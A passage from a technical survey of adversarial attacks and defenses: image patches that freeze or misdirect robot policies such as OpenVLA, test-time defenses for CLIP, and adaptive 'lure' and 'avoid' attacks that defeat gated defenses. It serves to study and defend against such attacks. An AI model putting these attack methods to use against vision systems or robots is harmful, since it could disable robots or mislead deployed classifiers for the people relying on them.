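SpatialVLA is another open policy that also uses information about three-dimensional position. Most of the attack's strength comes from optimizing over many instructions, and the synonym search adds 2 to 11 points.

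With a perturbation budget of 1/255, FreezeVLA almost never froze SpatialVLA, although that budget ruins CLIP's classification. But FreezeVLA has to produce one specific output without knowing the instruction, which is harder than causing an error of any kind. An attack that only aimed to make the arm move wrongly might succeed at 1/255, but *FreezeVLA* did not test one.

They argue that freezing lasts longer than other attacks because an arm that doesn't move leaves the camera's view unchanged, so the perturbation still fits the scene. Their success rates come from single images in the LIBERO data and don't measure how long a running robot would stay frozen. The gradients also pass through the whole policy, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure comes from the encoder and how much from the language model. An attacker would need to alter the camera's digital signal, since nobody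 can print a change of 4/255 across a whole scene.

### Hardening the encoder

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's encoder with a method much like FARE, but used patches instead of small perturbations. They also added an equally weighted loss term that keeps the output for clean images close to the original encoder's. They trained on all of EDPA's intermediate patches and restarted the patch from noise every 1,000 steps so that the encoder wouldn't learn to resist only one pattern. OpenVLA's average failure rate fell from 100% to 65.8% under EDPA and from 97.4% to 78.3% under UADA. Without a patch, the failure rate rose by 3.8 points on the Spatial suite and 5.3 on Object but fell by 4.1 on Goal, for an average rise of about 1.5 points. The defense helped least on long tasks, where 91.2% of attempts still failed under EDPA.

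In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested hardened versions of OpenVLA-OFT with an adaptive attack. The attack computes new patches against each hardened policy, using the same 50,000 steps as before, and one patch is placed in each camera's view. The table gives success rates, so higher is better.

| Encoder | Suite | No patch | Patch from the original policy | New patch |
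|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Goal | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Fine-tuned on EDPA patches | Goal | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Original | Long | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Fine-tuned on EDPA patches | Long | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

On long tasks, the new patch removed more than half of the defense's apparent gain. The defended policy still did far better than the original, and its clean success rate fell by less than a point.

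With an encoder fine-tuned on EDPA patches, OpenVLA succeeded on 60.4% of Goal tasks under EDPA but only 2.8% under AGSD, an attack that disrupts the policy's attention. With another fine-tuning method, SARF, it succeeded on 74.6% under EDPA and 73.0% under AGSD. Without patches, the SARF version succeeded on 79.0%, against 79.2% for the original. However, SARF comes from some of the same researchers, and the patches in this comparison were computed on the undefended policy, so SARF was not tested here against an attacker who has the new weights.

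#### Reusing a defense on other tasks

Developers often train a separate policy for each set of tasks, and hardening every one takes a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the weight changes from hardening one policy's encoder could protect another policy. They hardened encoders for the Spatial and Object suites and subtracted the original weights from the new ones. Adding the Spatial difference to the Goal policy's encoder raised success under fixed patches from 22.2% to 87.2%, with no adversarial training on Goal. Because the rest of the Goal policy stayed the same, this is further evidence that much of the failure under EDPA comes from the encoder.

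Averaging the Spatial and Object differences worked worse than using the Spatial difference alone. The two are nearly orthogonal (cosine 0.09), so their average is only about 74% as long as either. Scaling the average back up by a factor of 1.35 raised success on Goal from 76.6% to 95.4% and on Long from 62.0% to 79.4%, but doubling it lowered success both with and without patches. For π0, applying the rescaled average lowered clean success on long tasks by 5.2 points.

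### Checking the picture against the joint sensors

A patch can change what the encoder represents but not the angles of the robot's joints. Wang, Li and Xu use this to detect attacks without retraining. From the joint sensors, the arm's known shape and the camera's position, a program calculates which image patches should show the arm. It then scores every patch by how arm-like its features are, and computes

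$$D=\sqrt{\sum_k \pi_k\,\min_{j\in R}\|\mathbf{c}_k-\mathbf{c}_j\|_2^2}\,,$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of arm-like evidence in patch $k$, $\mathbf{c}_k$ is that patch's center, and $R$ is the set of patches where the arm should be. $D$ is large when the policy's features place the arm somewhere it can't be. The program then hides the image patches that contribute most to the mismatch from the encoder's attention layers.

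With this defense, OpenVLA's success under UADA rose from zero to between 45% and 75% across the four suites, and its clean success changed by at most 3 points. When the attacker added $D$ to the attack's objective, patches that escaped detection also lost most of their effect, but this was tested only for UADA on one suite. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge that the method also can't detect an attack that makes the policy mistake one object for another without changing the arm's features.

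### Patches on real robots

Most of these figures come from the LIBERO simulation benchmark, where a program inserts the patch into the image without blur or shading. Three of the studies also used real robot arms.

Wang, Han and colleagues ran 100 trials with an industrial arm and one webcam. With the UADA patch, the arm failed in just over 43% of them, compared with 100% in simulation. They had randomly sheared and rotated the patch during optimization so that it would tolerate changes of angle. They don't give a failure rate for the same tasks without a patch, so some of the 43% may be ordinary failures.

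Wang, Li and Xu instructed an OpenVLA-controlled arm to put a toy duck in a bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, in 5 with a UPA patch, and in 16 with the patch and their defense. This physical test covered only one task in one room. They varied lighting and background only in simulation, where the detector still separated attacked images from clean ones well.

Zhang and colleagues ran the largest physical test, evaluating π0 on four tasks with 100 trials for each task and condition. They varied object positions, camera viewpoints and sensing conditions.

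| Condition | Average success |
|---|---|
| Original policy, no patch | 68.0% |
| Original policy, printed EDPA patches | 20.3% |
| Encoder hardened on the same task, printed patches | 48.5% |
| Encoder hardened with changes from two other tasks, printed patches | 45.8% |

The patches therefore still work after printing and a moderate change of viewpoint. Zhang and colleagues report no clean success rates for the hardened policies on the real arm, so it is unknown how much the defense reduces clean performance there.

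The strongest attacks on two-camera policies also assume a separate patch for each view. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate on long tasks was 68.4% with a patch only in the fixed camera's view, 48.2% with one only in the wrist camera's view, and 10.0% with both. A single sticker would look different to the two cameras, and its appearance to the wrist camera would change as the arm moved. Xu and colleagues couldn't compute how one patch would look from both views, so they optimized a separate patch for each.

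## Test-time defenses for CLIP

Fine-tuning CLIP's encoder on attacked images makes it less accurate on ordinary ones. Test-time defenses avoid that training by correcting each image, or the text prompts that CLIP compares it with, during classification. In tests on 16 datasets with perturbations of 1/255, three such defenses raised the average accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder under attack from 1.0% to between 51% and 58%, and lowered its accuracy on clean images by less than three percentage points. The first defense of this kind for CLIP, test-time counterattack, reached 24.5% in the same tests and almost 0% under a stronger attack.

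All accuracies under attack in this section were measured against attackers who ignore the defense. These attackers have the encoder's weights and compute the altered image as if CLIP would classify it directly. The defender then corrects the image before CLIP classifies it. Attackers who plan for the correction do better, and the next section covers them.

### Small noise moves attacked images less

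Xing and colleagues based test-time counterattack (TTC) on an observation about random noise. They added noise $n$ to an image $x$, drawing each value uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, and measured how far the embedding moved as a fraction of its length:

$$\tau(x)=\frac{\|\phi(x+n)-\phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

Xing and colleagues averaged the drift ratio $\tau$ (unrelated to the softmax temperature, which shares the symbol) over 100 images from each of 16 datasets, before and after an attack at 1/255. With noise of up to 1/255 or 4/255, the embeddings of attacked images moved much less than those of clean ones. With stronger noise, the ratio rose sharply for attacked images and steadily for clean ones. Xing and colleagues call the small movement of attacked images under weaker noise "false stability" and describe the attacked image as trapped in a "toxic surrounding".

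The finding was unexpected, since the developers of Hedge Defense, an earlier test-time defense for adversarially trained classifiers, had reported that small noise disturbs attacked images more than clean ones. Xing and colleagues explain it by saying that PGD moves an image along the direction to which the embedding reacts most strongly, and that random noise has almost no component in that direction. But random noise has just as small a component in any single direction at a clean image. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the embedding with respect to the pixels, and the noise values are independent with variance $s^2$, then to a first approximation

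$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Jn\|_2^2=s^2\,\|J\|_F^2,$$

where $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of all squared derivatives. False stability therefore means that these derivatives are smaller overall at the attacked image, relative to the embedding's length. The measurements support that, but the argument about directions doesn't explain it.

### The counterattack

TTC corrects the image with a second perturbation, which pushes the embedding as far as possible from where the attacker left it:

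$$\delta_{\text{ttc}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 4/255}\ \|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\|_2 .$$

Here $x$ is the image as the defender receives it. The objective is the same as in the label-free attack, so the defender needs neither the true class nor any training, but it does not guide the image toward the correct class. The same procedure does damage when applied to a clean image, so TTC uses the drift ratio to decide which images to counterattack. Xing and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 after looking only at clean images.

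Suppose an attacker has changed each pixel value in a photograph of a cat by up to 1/255 so that CLIP labels it a dog, and that the embedding has a length of 10.

1. TTC adds random noise of up to 4/255 to every color value. The embedding moves by 1.2, so $\tau$ is 0.12.
2. Because 0.12 is below 0.2, TTC treats the photograph as attacked. At 0.2 or above, it would have stopped here, and CLIP would have classified the photograph with the noise still on it.
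3. Starting from that noise, TTC takes two PGD steps that push the embedding away from the "dog" embedding, and clips the perturbation to 4/255 after each. The noise gives the first step a direction.
4. TTC now has three perturbations: the initial noise and the results of the two steps. It averages them with weights proportional to $e^{2j}$ for step $j$, which come to 1.6%, 11.7% and 86.7%. A color value that these three perturbations raised by 1, 3 and 4 pixel steps ends up about 3.8 steps higher.
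5. CLIP classifies the photograph with the averaged perturbation added.

The defender's perturbation budget is four times the attacker's, so TTC can undo the whole attack and perturb the image further. Depending on the image, the embedding may end up near "cat" or a third class.

In tests by Xing and colleagues on 16 datasets, TTC raised average accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 from 2.7% to 39.2%. Random noise of the same size alone gave only 3.9%. Average clean accuracy fell from 61.5% to 59.8%, but the threshold worked badly on some datasets. On clean ImageNet images, noise alone left accuracy almost unchanged at 59.3%, while TTC lowered it to 49.4%, so the counterattack must have run on many unattacked images.

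For attacks at 4/255, Xing and colleagues increased the number of counterattack steps from two to five. Accuracy under attack rose from 0.1% to 20.6%, but clean accuracy fell to 56.0%. Because more steps also lowered accuracy on images with weaker perturbations, they recommend no more than three when the attack strength is unknown.

### Three other ways to correct a prediction

#### Tuning the prompt

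R-TPT, which Sheng, Liang and colleagues published in 2025, leaves the image as it is and changes the text. It makes many altered copies of the image and adjusts the prompt around the class names to reduce the entropy of CLIP's prediction for each copy:

$$H(p)=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k .$$

Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability. R-TPT then combines the predictions for the copies and gives more weight to those that seem reliable. The encoder's parameters don't change.

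Low entropy doesn't make a prediction correct, since CLIP can wrongly label an attacked image "dog" with 98% confidence. The method presumably works because the attacker optimized the perturbation for one arrangement of pixels. Cropping or flipping the image disrupts that arrangement, and CLIP then classifies enough of the copies correctly.

#### Pulling toward a blurred copy

Contrastive Spectral Rectification (CSR), by Nie and colleagues, builds on their finding that small-budget attacks work through middle and high frequencies. The defender blurs the image with a low-pass filter to get $x_{\text{low}}$ and compares the two embeddings. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, CSR leaves the image alone. Otherwise it looks for a perturbation of up to 4/255 that maximizes

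$$\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\lambda\cos\big(\phi(x+\delta),\phi(x)\big).$$

The first term pulls the embedding toward that of the blurred copy, and the second, like TTC, pushes it away from the embedding that the attacker produced. CSR takes three steps and keeps the perturbation with the highest score.

Giving CLIP a blurred image is a weaker defense, because blurring also removes details that distinguish similar classes. Low-pass filtering alone left 34.5% accuracy at 1/255 on the 16 datasets. On the six general datasets, accuracy under attack was 44.7% with only the push term of the objective, 51.6% with only the pull term and 69.8% with both.

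#### Planting a detector in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden change to a model's weights that makes it respond in a fixed way to a secret trigger. Attackers normally plant backdoors, but in *Backdoor as Probe* (BaP), Wang and colleagues plant one as an alarm. They took 1,000 ImageNet images with PGD-attacked copies and computed the average change that the attack causes in the activations entering a linear map in layer 6 of the encoder. They kept only the part of this change that lies in directions clean images barely use, which gave a trigger direction $t$. They also chose an output direction $y$ that clean images barely use. The smallest change to the layer's weight matrix $W$ that turns $t$ into $y$ is

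$$W'=W+\frac{y\,t^{\top}}{\|t\|_2^2}.$$

For an image with activation $h$, the detector reads how far the layer's output extends along $y$:

$$\hat y^{\top}W'h=\hat y^{\top}Wh+\frac{\|y\|_2}{\|t\|_2}\,\hat t^{\top}h ,$$

where hats mark vectors scaled to length one. Wang and colleagues set the lengths of $y$ and $t$ to 40 and 5, so the edit multiplies the activation's component along the trigger by eight. That component is already present in the layer's input, and a defender could read it there without editing the weights. They derived $y$ from a phrase such as "a white teapot", but the phrase hardly matters. Accuracy under attack stayed between 52.1% and 52.3% with four different phrases.

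BaP flags an image if its response reaches 1.93, the 95th percentile for clean calibration images, so about one clean ImageNet image in twenty triggers a false alarm. It repairs flagged images with two counterattack steps like TTC's, then a third step that moves the layer 6 activation back toward directions typical of clean images. The third step alone gives 22.3% accuracy under attack, and all three together give 52.3%. As with CSR, pushing the embedding away from its attacked position works much better when the defense also specifies where to move it.

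### Results at 1/255

Wang and colleagues compared test-time defenses on the same 16 datasets with a ViT-B/16 encoder, using ten steps of PGD at 1/255. They describe CSR but leave it out of their tables. The table here includes CSR because Nie and colleagues tested it with the same datasets, encoder and attack, and their figures for the other defenses match Wang's exactly. TTE (test-time transformation ensembling) is a simple baseline that averages CLIP's predictions over flipped and cropped copies of each image. The last two columns give the time per image on one RTX 4090 graphics card.

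| Defense | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 1/255 | Time, clean image | Time, attacked image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3.4 ms | 3.4 ms |
| TTE | 63.2% | 23.7% | 5.4 ms | 5.4 ms |
| TTC | 55.0% | 24.5% | 33.2 ms | 35.1 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176.5 ms | 176.2 ms |
| BaP | 61.1% | 52.3% | 3.8 ms | 57.4 ms |
| CSR | 62.9% | 58.1% | 4.2 ms | 26.2 ms |

R-TPT protects CLIP about as well as BaP and keeps slightly more clean accuracy, but it takes 52 times as long as undefended CLIP on every image. BaP and CSR take extra time only on images they flag. Wang and colleagues report an average of 30.6 ms for BaP, which is the mean of the clean and attacked times and so assumes that half of all images are attacked. For a service that is rarely attacked, the average would be much closer to 4 ms. TTC takes almost as long on clean images as on attacked ones, so its threshold saves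 little time in this implementation.

TTC's 24.5% is well below the 39.2% that its developers, Xing and colleagues, reported. The encoder seems to account for part of the difference. Wang and colleagues measured 30.9% for TTC with the ViT-B/32 encoder, and Xing and colleagues' clean accuracies look more like that encoder's. The rest may come from implementation details. The ranking of the defenses also differs between papers. Anti-adversary, which perturbs an image to strengthen CLIP's current prediction, scored 12.0% to TTC's 39.2% in the original TTC paper, but 34.4% to TTC's 24.5% in *Backdoor as Probe*.

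Which defense does best also depends on the encoder. CSR beat BaP on ViT-B/16, but on ViT-B/32 BaP kept 49.2% accuracy under attack, compared with about 41% for CSR and 37.6% for R-TPT. (The CSR figure is a weighted average of the results Nie and colleagues report for four dataset groups.) Averages also hide differences between datasets. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, R-TPT scored 51.0% and BaP 39.6%, while on EuroSAT's satellite images, BaP scored 42.0% and R-TPT 22.3%.

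Nie and colleagues' results for adversarially fine-tuned encoders suggest that the attack adapts little to the model under test. FARE's encoder, for example, averaged 50.1% accuracy on clean images and 48.9% on attacked ones, and TeCoA's did slightly better on attacked CIFAR-10 images than on clean ones. White-box attacks normally lower these encoders' accuracy much more. The researchers probably computed the attacked images once on the original CLIP and reused them for every defense.

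### Stronger attacks

Both papers also report the comparison at 4/255 with 50 attack steps. The second attack in the table is the targeted version of Auto-PGD that the papers label AutoAttack. The table combines the papers' averages for four groups of datasets, weighting each group by its number of datasets.

| Defense | PGD at 4/255 | Targeted Auto-PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
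| TTC | 8% | 0% |
| R-TPT | 35% | 30% |
| BaP | 42% | 22% |
| CSR | 64% | 52% |

TTC's accuracy under Auto-PGD was 0.6% on the general datasets and 0.0% on the fine-grained and scene datasets. BaP scores higher than R-TPT under PGD but about half as high under Auto-PGD. A ranking based on PGD alone would therefore have been misleading, even though the two attacks have the same budget and neither was designed against any of these defenses.

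#### Attacked images that score higher than clean ones

CSR's accuracy rises from 58.1% at 1/255 to 64% under PGD at 4/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the perturbation budget, because every perturbation within 1/255 is also within 4/255. CSR's true robust accuracy at 4/255 is therefore at most 58.1%, and the larger attack failed on some images where the smaller one had fooled CLIP.

The 64% is also slightly above the 63.6% that undefended CLIP scores on clean images. At 1/255, CSR is much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones for some datasets. On Country211, where CLIP has to guess the country where a photograph was taken, CSR classified 22.9% of attacked photographs correctly and 16.6% of clean ones.

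Nie and colleagues suggest that attacked images carry information about the decision boundary that CSR can use. The attacker computes each perturbation to push the image away from its true label, even if CLIP would have misclassified the clean image. Because the perturbation depends on the true label, a defense that moves the embedding in the opposite direction can recover that label even when CLIP would have missed it on the clean image. A real attacker would have no reason to perturb an image that CLIP already misclassifies.

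Comparing attack objectives partly tests the idea that CSR gains from attacks aimed away from the correct answer. On ImageNet at 4/255, CSR scored 60.3% when PGD pushed the image away from its true class description, 46.9% when it pushed the image toward a chosen wrong class, and 49.7% when it used no class, which fits the idea. BaP showed a different pattern, with 34.6%, 36.1% and 42.4%, so the explanation may apply mainly to CSR. TTC did badly under all three, with 2.7%, 25.4% and 10.2%.

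#### Patches, colors and vision-language models

CSR depends on the perturbation being in the frequencies that its filter removes. Nie and colleagues tested this with two attacks that don't limit how much each pixel can change. One puts a 32-by-32-pixel adversarial patch in a corner of the image, and the other shifts the colors of the whole image.

| Attack | No defense | TTC | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
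| None | 63.9% | 40.9% | 62.5% |
| Corner patch | 0.0% | 30.0% | 57.3% |
| Color shift | 2.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% |

Filtering blurs away most of an adversarial patch, so the blurred copy is still a reliable reference for correcting the embedding. A color shift also changes the low frequencies, which filtering keeps, so CSR pulls the embedding toward a misleading copy.

Because CSR, BaP and TTC change only the image or the encoder, developers can also use them with a vision-language model. A GPT-based judge scored LLaVA's captions on a scale where undefended LLaVA gets 100 on clean images. With attacks of size 16/255, BaP raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 under M-Attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under FOA-Attack, so the captions stayed mostly wrong. TTC raised it even less. Under V-Attack, at the same size, CSR raised the score from 21.3 to 64.3, while TTC raised it to 24.1. No published test compares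 BaP and CSR on LLaVA against the same attack, so the gap between them could come from the attacks as much as from the defenses.

### Why a fixed correction fails as attacks grow

TTC, CSR and BaP each use a fixed number of steps and a fixed budget for every image they correct. But the attacker chooses the attack strength, and a correction that reverses a change of 1/255 may be too small to reverse one of 4/255.

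Kim and Um (2026), in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, report that TTC's accuracy on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, fell from 78.8% under a one-step attack at 1/255 to 26.3% under a 100-step attack at 4/255. Across ten datasets with the ViT-B/32 encoder, TTC kept 6.8% accuracy under the stronger attack and R-TPT kept 37.5%.

Kim and Um blame two design choices. TTC steers away from a single embedding, that of the attacked image, and this becomes a poor guide when the attack is strong. TTC also decides whether to act based on the reaction to random noise, which says little about how badly an image is corrupted. Their own defense, Multi-view guided Adaptive Counterattack (MAC), works on two versions of the image: the original, and a copy that a program has slightly rotated, shifted or rescaled and sometimes also blurred, recolored or made noisier. MAC runs a counterattack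 on each, with four steps and a budget of 8/255. It then alters each version again at random and measures how far the embedding moves. On average this distance $d$ grows with the strength of the attack, unlike the reaction to small noise. MAC multiplies the counterattack by the weight

$$w=\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-0.7}{0.01}\right),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}},$$

and averages CLIP's scores for the two versions. MAC kept 45.2% accuracy on the ten datasets under the strong attack and 58.7% on clean images, against 58.9% for undefended CLIP. On Caltech101 it scored 82.0% under the weak attack and 80.6% under the strong one.

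The weight works almost like a switch, rising from 5% to 95% as $d$ goes from 0.67 to 0.73, although Kim and Um present it as a way to match the correction to the damage. Using two versions instead of one improved accuracy by only about five points. Most of MAC's 38-point lead over TTC must therefore come from its better test for attacked images, its larger budget, and its use of more steps. The test matters a great deal, since accuracy stayed very low when Kim and Um put TTC's noise test into MAC, even with a gradual weight in place of the hard threshold. They don't report how TTC would do with MAC's budget.

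MAC averaged 21.3% and R-TPT 20.8% under DI²-FGSM, which randomly resizes the image at each step. The attack was not designed for either defense, but both depend on altered copies of the image, and the resizing is meant to make the perturbation survive that kind of alteration.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, adjust the strength of the correction for each image. Their starting point is an existing method that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, averages the embeddings to get an anchor $a(x)$, and moves the original embedding toward the anchor and beyond it:

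$$\tilde\phi(x)=\phi(x)+\alpha\big[a(x)-\phi(x)\big],\qquad \alpha>1 .$$

The amount of noise determines where the anchor lies. Malik and colleagues tested different amounts on 12 datasets and found that the defense needed little noise against weak attacks and a lot against strong ones, and that no single amount worked for every attack. Clean accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased.

To estimate the right amount for an image, they measure how far its embedding moves under weak noise, $d_{\text{low}}$, and under strong noise, $d_{\text{high}}$, and compute

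$$r(x)=\frac{d_{\text{high}}-d_{\text{low}}}{d_{\text{low}}},\qquad \sigma_{\text{corr}}(x)=0.03+0.042\,r(x),$$

where $\sigma_{\text{corr}}$ is the scale of the noise used for the anchor. False stability makes this ratio useful. Suppose weak noise moves a clean embedding by 0.3 and strong noise moves it by 0.6. Then $r$ is 1 and the noise scale is 0.072. If the attacked version moves by only 0.1 under weak noise and also by 0.6 under strong noise, $r$ is 5 and the scale is 0.24, more than three times as large. The ratio overlaps for clean and weakly attacked images, so ReACT-CLIP also checks how much CLIP's class probabilities change when a program slightly shifts or crops the picture. It corrects the image only if the sum of the two measures passes a threshold.

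Malik and colleagues report about 60% accuracy on the 12 datasets under ten-step PGD at every budget from 1/255 to 16/255, up to 46.5 points above the best competing defense. They calibrated the formula for $\sigma_{\text{corr}}$ on Caltech256 images attacked with the same ten-step PGD at four budgets in that range. Caltech256 is also one of the 12 test datasets. The steady accuracy therefore shows that the correction can adapt to an attack's strength when the attack is of the kind used for calibration.

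## Test-time defenses against attackers who know them

Test-time defenses recover most of CLIP's accuracy under attacks that ignore them, but lose much of it when the attacker accounts for the defense. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports that, on six datasets at a budget of 4/255, its defense kept about 80% accuracy under an ordinary PGD attack and about 8% under an attack that included the defense in its calculations. Accuracy with test-time counterattack (TTC), which pushes an image's embedding away from where the attacker left it, fell from 16% to 1%. A 2026 study found that six recent defenses for CLIP fail under basic attacks that account for them.

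### Correcting an embedding with five altered views

ATAC leaves the image and the encoder's weights alone and corrects the embedding. A program makes five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees to either side, and the encoder turns each into a vector. If $f_x$ is the embedding of the received image and $f_{x_i}$ that of the $i$-th copy, the drift vectors and their average are

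$$d_i=f_x-f_{x_i},\qquad \bar d=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}d_i .$$

Su and Balogh found that the five drift vectors of an attacked image point in nearly the same direction, while those of a clean image scatter. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) reports the same pattern under a range of other transformations. ATAC measures the agreement as

$$\tau=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos(d_i,\bar d),$$

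and it replaces the embedding with $f_x+7\bar d$, rescaled to length one, only if $\tau$ exceeds 0.85. Suppose that all five drift vectors have the same length and that every pair of them has the same cosine $c$. Then $\tau=\sqrt{(1+4c)/5}$, so five unrelated directions still give 0.45, and the threshold requires a pairwise cosine of about 0.65. The threshold matters a great deal. At 0.7 or below, ATAC corrected so many clean images that its clean accuracy became extremely low.

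The printed formula moves the embedding away from the five copies, but ATAC relies on the idea that flips and rotations weaken an attack, which implies a step toward the copies. The sign is probably a typo, though the pseudocode for the adaptive attack repeats it.

ATAC takes 18 seconds to process 1,000 images on one graphics card, compared with 3.6 seconds for undefended CLIP and 916 for the prompt-tuning defense R-TPT. Its accuracy under attack depends on the kind of transformation it uses. When random color changes replaced the flip and rotations, that accuracy fell from 76.6% to 2.7% on samples from five datasets.

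### When attacked images score higher than clean ones

ATAC averaged 80.9% accuracy over 13 datasets with CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder under ten steps of PGD at 4/255, compared with 33.1% for R-TPT and 19.7% for TTC. Its accuracy on clean images averaged 60.2% and was lower than its accuracy on attacked images on every dataset. On Country211, the country-guessing task, it classified 65.55% of attacked images correctly and 16.45% of clean ones.

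ATAC's extra accuracy on attacked images can't be used to find out where a photograph was taken, because computing the attack requires knowing the location. Su and Balogh explain the extra accuracy much as Nie and colleagues explained CSR's, arguing that an attack on the true label pushes the embedding in a direction that a defense can use to move it back.

A simplified calculation shows how the correction can go past the starting point. Let $u$ be the clean embedding and $u+\Delta$ the attacked one, and suppose that flipping or rotating the image removes a fraction $\kappa$ of the displacement $\Delta$. A step toward the copies with strength $\alpha$ then gives

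$$u+\Delta-\alpha\kappa\Delta=u-(\alpha\kappa-1)\Delta .$$

With $\alpha=7$ and $\kappa=0.5$, the correction moves the embedding past its starting point by 2.5 times the attack's displacement, toward the true class. Suppose CLIP scores the true country 0.02 below another one on the clean photograph, and the attack widens the gap by 0.10. The correction puts the true country 0.23 ahead, before rescaling. Without an attack, there is no $\Delta$ to reverse, and CLIP's answer stays wrong.

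Su and Balogh tested their explanation with attacks that use less information about the true label. One stops PGD as soon as CLIP's answer is wrong, so that the embedding moves less. The others are label-free and targeted. The table gives averages over six datasets at 4/255. The clean accuracies are averaged from the main results for the same datasets.

| Attack | Undefended CLIP | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
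| None | 60.8% | 58.1% |
| PGD on the true label | 0.0% | 81.4% |
| AutoAttack | 0.1% | 60.2% |
| PGD, stopped at the first wrong answer | 0.0% | 54.1% |
| Label-free PGD | 10.0% | 37.5% |
| Targeted PGD | 0.2% | 35.4% |

The early-stopped attack uses only part of the steps, so it is weaker against plain CLIP, yet it lowers ATAC's accuracy by 27 points more than the full attack does. On DTD, a set of texture photographs, ATAC still scored higher under the early-stopped attack (49.7%) than on clean images (38.5%), although Su and Balogh write that the excess over clean accuracy disappears completely in these tests.

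They also note that ATAC under these attacks matches or beats other defenses in most cases. But the other defenses' figures come from ordinary PGD. The type of attack can also change the results, since TTC did much better under a targeted attack than under an untargeted one in *Backdoor as Probe*. A fair comparison would run every defense against every attack.

#### Counting only images that CLIP had right

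Malik and colleagues, who developed ReACT-CLIP, call this effect label leakage and measured it on two related defenses, AOM and DefendCLIP. Both use the noise-averaging correction that ReACT-CLIP builds on, but DefendCLIP applies it only to images it flags as attacked. Undefended CLIP has a clean accuracy of 66.5% over 12 datasets with more than 140,000 test images. With strong enough corrections, the measured accuracy under attack exceeded this, reaching 73.5% at 1/255 and 85.3% at 16/255.

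As a control, they applied the correction to unattacked images that CLIP misclassifies, and almost none became correct. When they attacked the same images first, the correction led CLIP to classify up to about two thirds of them correctly. The extra correct answers therefore depend on information that the attack added.

The remedy is to attack only images that CLIP classifies correctly and pass the others through the defense unaltered. Under this protocol, no setting of either defense exceeded 66.5%. The inflation is smaller at DefendCLIP's published settings, 3.7 points at 1/255 and 4.5 at 4/255.

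ATAC's results haven't been rescored this way, but the clean accuracies give a minimum for the leakage. Undefended CLIP classifies about 15.25% of Country211 photographs correctly, so at least 50 of the 65.55 points come from photographs that it misclassifies even without an attack. Averaged over the 13 datasets, at least 18 of the 80.9 points are leakage.

### Luring the correction and avoiding it

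Removing leakage makes the count accurate, but the attack still does not take the defense into account. An adaptive attack on ATAC must compute its gradient through the five copies, the gate and the correction.

The gate blocks the gradient, because a yes-or-no threshold doesn't change when $\tau$ changes slightly. Su and Balogh replaced it during the attack with a smooth version,

$$g=\sigma\big(40\,(\tau-0.85)\big),\qquad f^*=f_x+7g\,\bar d,$$

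where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. At $\tau=0.75$ the correction is almost off ($g$ is 0.02), and at 0.95 it is almost fully on (0.98). The attacker follows the smooth version, and the defender still uses the hard one.

Randomness poses a different problem. TTC adds random noise to the image, so a gradient computed for one draw of the noise may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation solves this by averaging over many draws $t_1,\dots,t_K$ of the random step:

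$$\nabla_\delta\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(x+\delta)),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L\big(f(t_j(x+\delta)),y\big).$$

In the attack on TTC, Su and Balogh averaged the measured reaction to noise over 40 draws, which favors perturbations that work for most draws. ATAC's flip and rotations are fixed, so an attacker can compute the gradient through all five copies without sampling.

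A gated defense gives the attacker two ways to win. In the "avoid" strategy, the altered image has to fool plain CLIP while keeping $\tau$ low, so that ATAC leaves the embedding alone:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(f_x,y)-\tau .$$

The "lure" strategy does the opposite. It raises $\tau$ so that the correction does run, and maximizes the loss on the corrected embedding:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ L(f^*,y)+\tau .$$

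The signs of the gate term are reversed for TTC because it acts on images that react little to noise. The table gives accuracy at 4/255.

| Dataset | TTC, PGD | TTC, lure | ATAC, PGD | ATAC, avoid | ATAC, lure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 9.1% | 0.8% | 86.3% | 11.3% | 5.8% |
| Caltech256 | 27.3% | 4.6% | 90.9% | 47.5% | 15.8% |
| OxfordPets | 24.6% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 45.8% | 10.8% |
| Stanford Cars | 12.8% | 0.0% | 70.8% | 18.3% | 4.2% |
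| EuroSAT | 13.6% | 0.8% | 66.6% | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| DTD | 11.4% | 0.4% | 76.1% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Average | 16.5% | 1.1% | 79.7% | 24.6% | 7.7% |

The averages here are the means of the rows. Su and Balogh report slightly different averages, including 76.67% for ATAC under PGD, 7.21% for ATAC under the lure attack, and 1.28% for TTC under the lure attack. The differences do not materially change the results.

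Luring worked better than avoiding. Su and Balogh attribute this to raising the loss without a target, which moves the embedding far in one direction, aligning the drift vectors and triggering the gate the attacker wants to avoid. If they are right, an avoiding attack that aimed at a chosen class or stopped early might do better than the 24.6% in the table.

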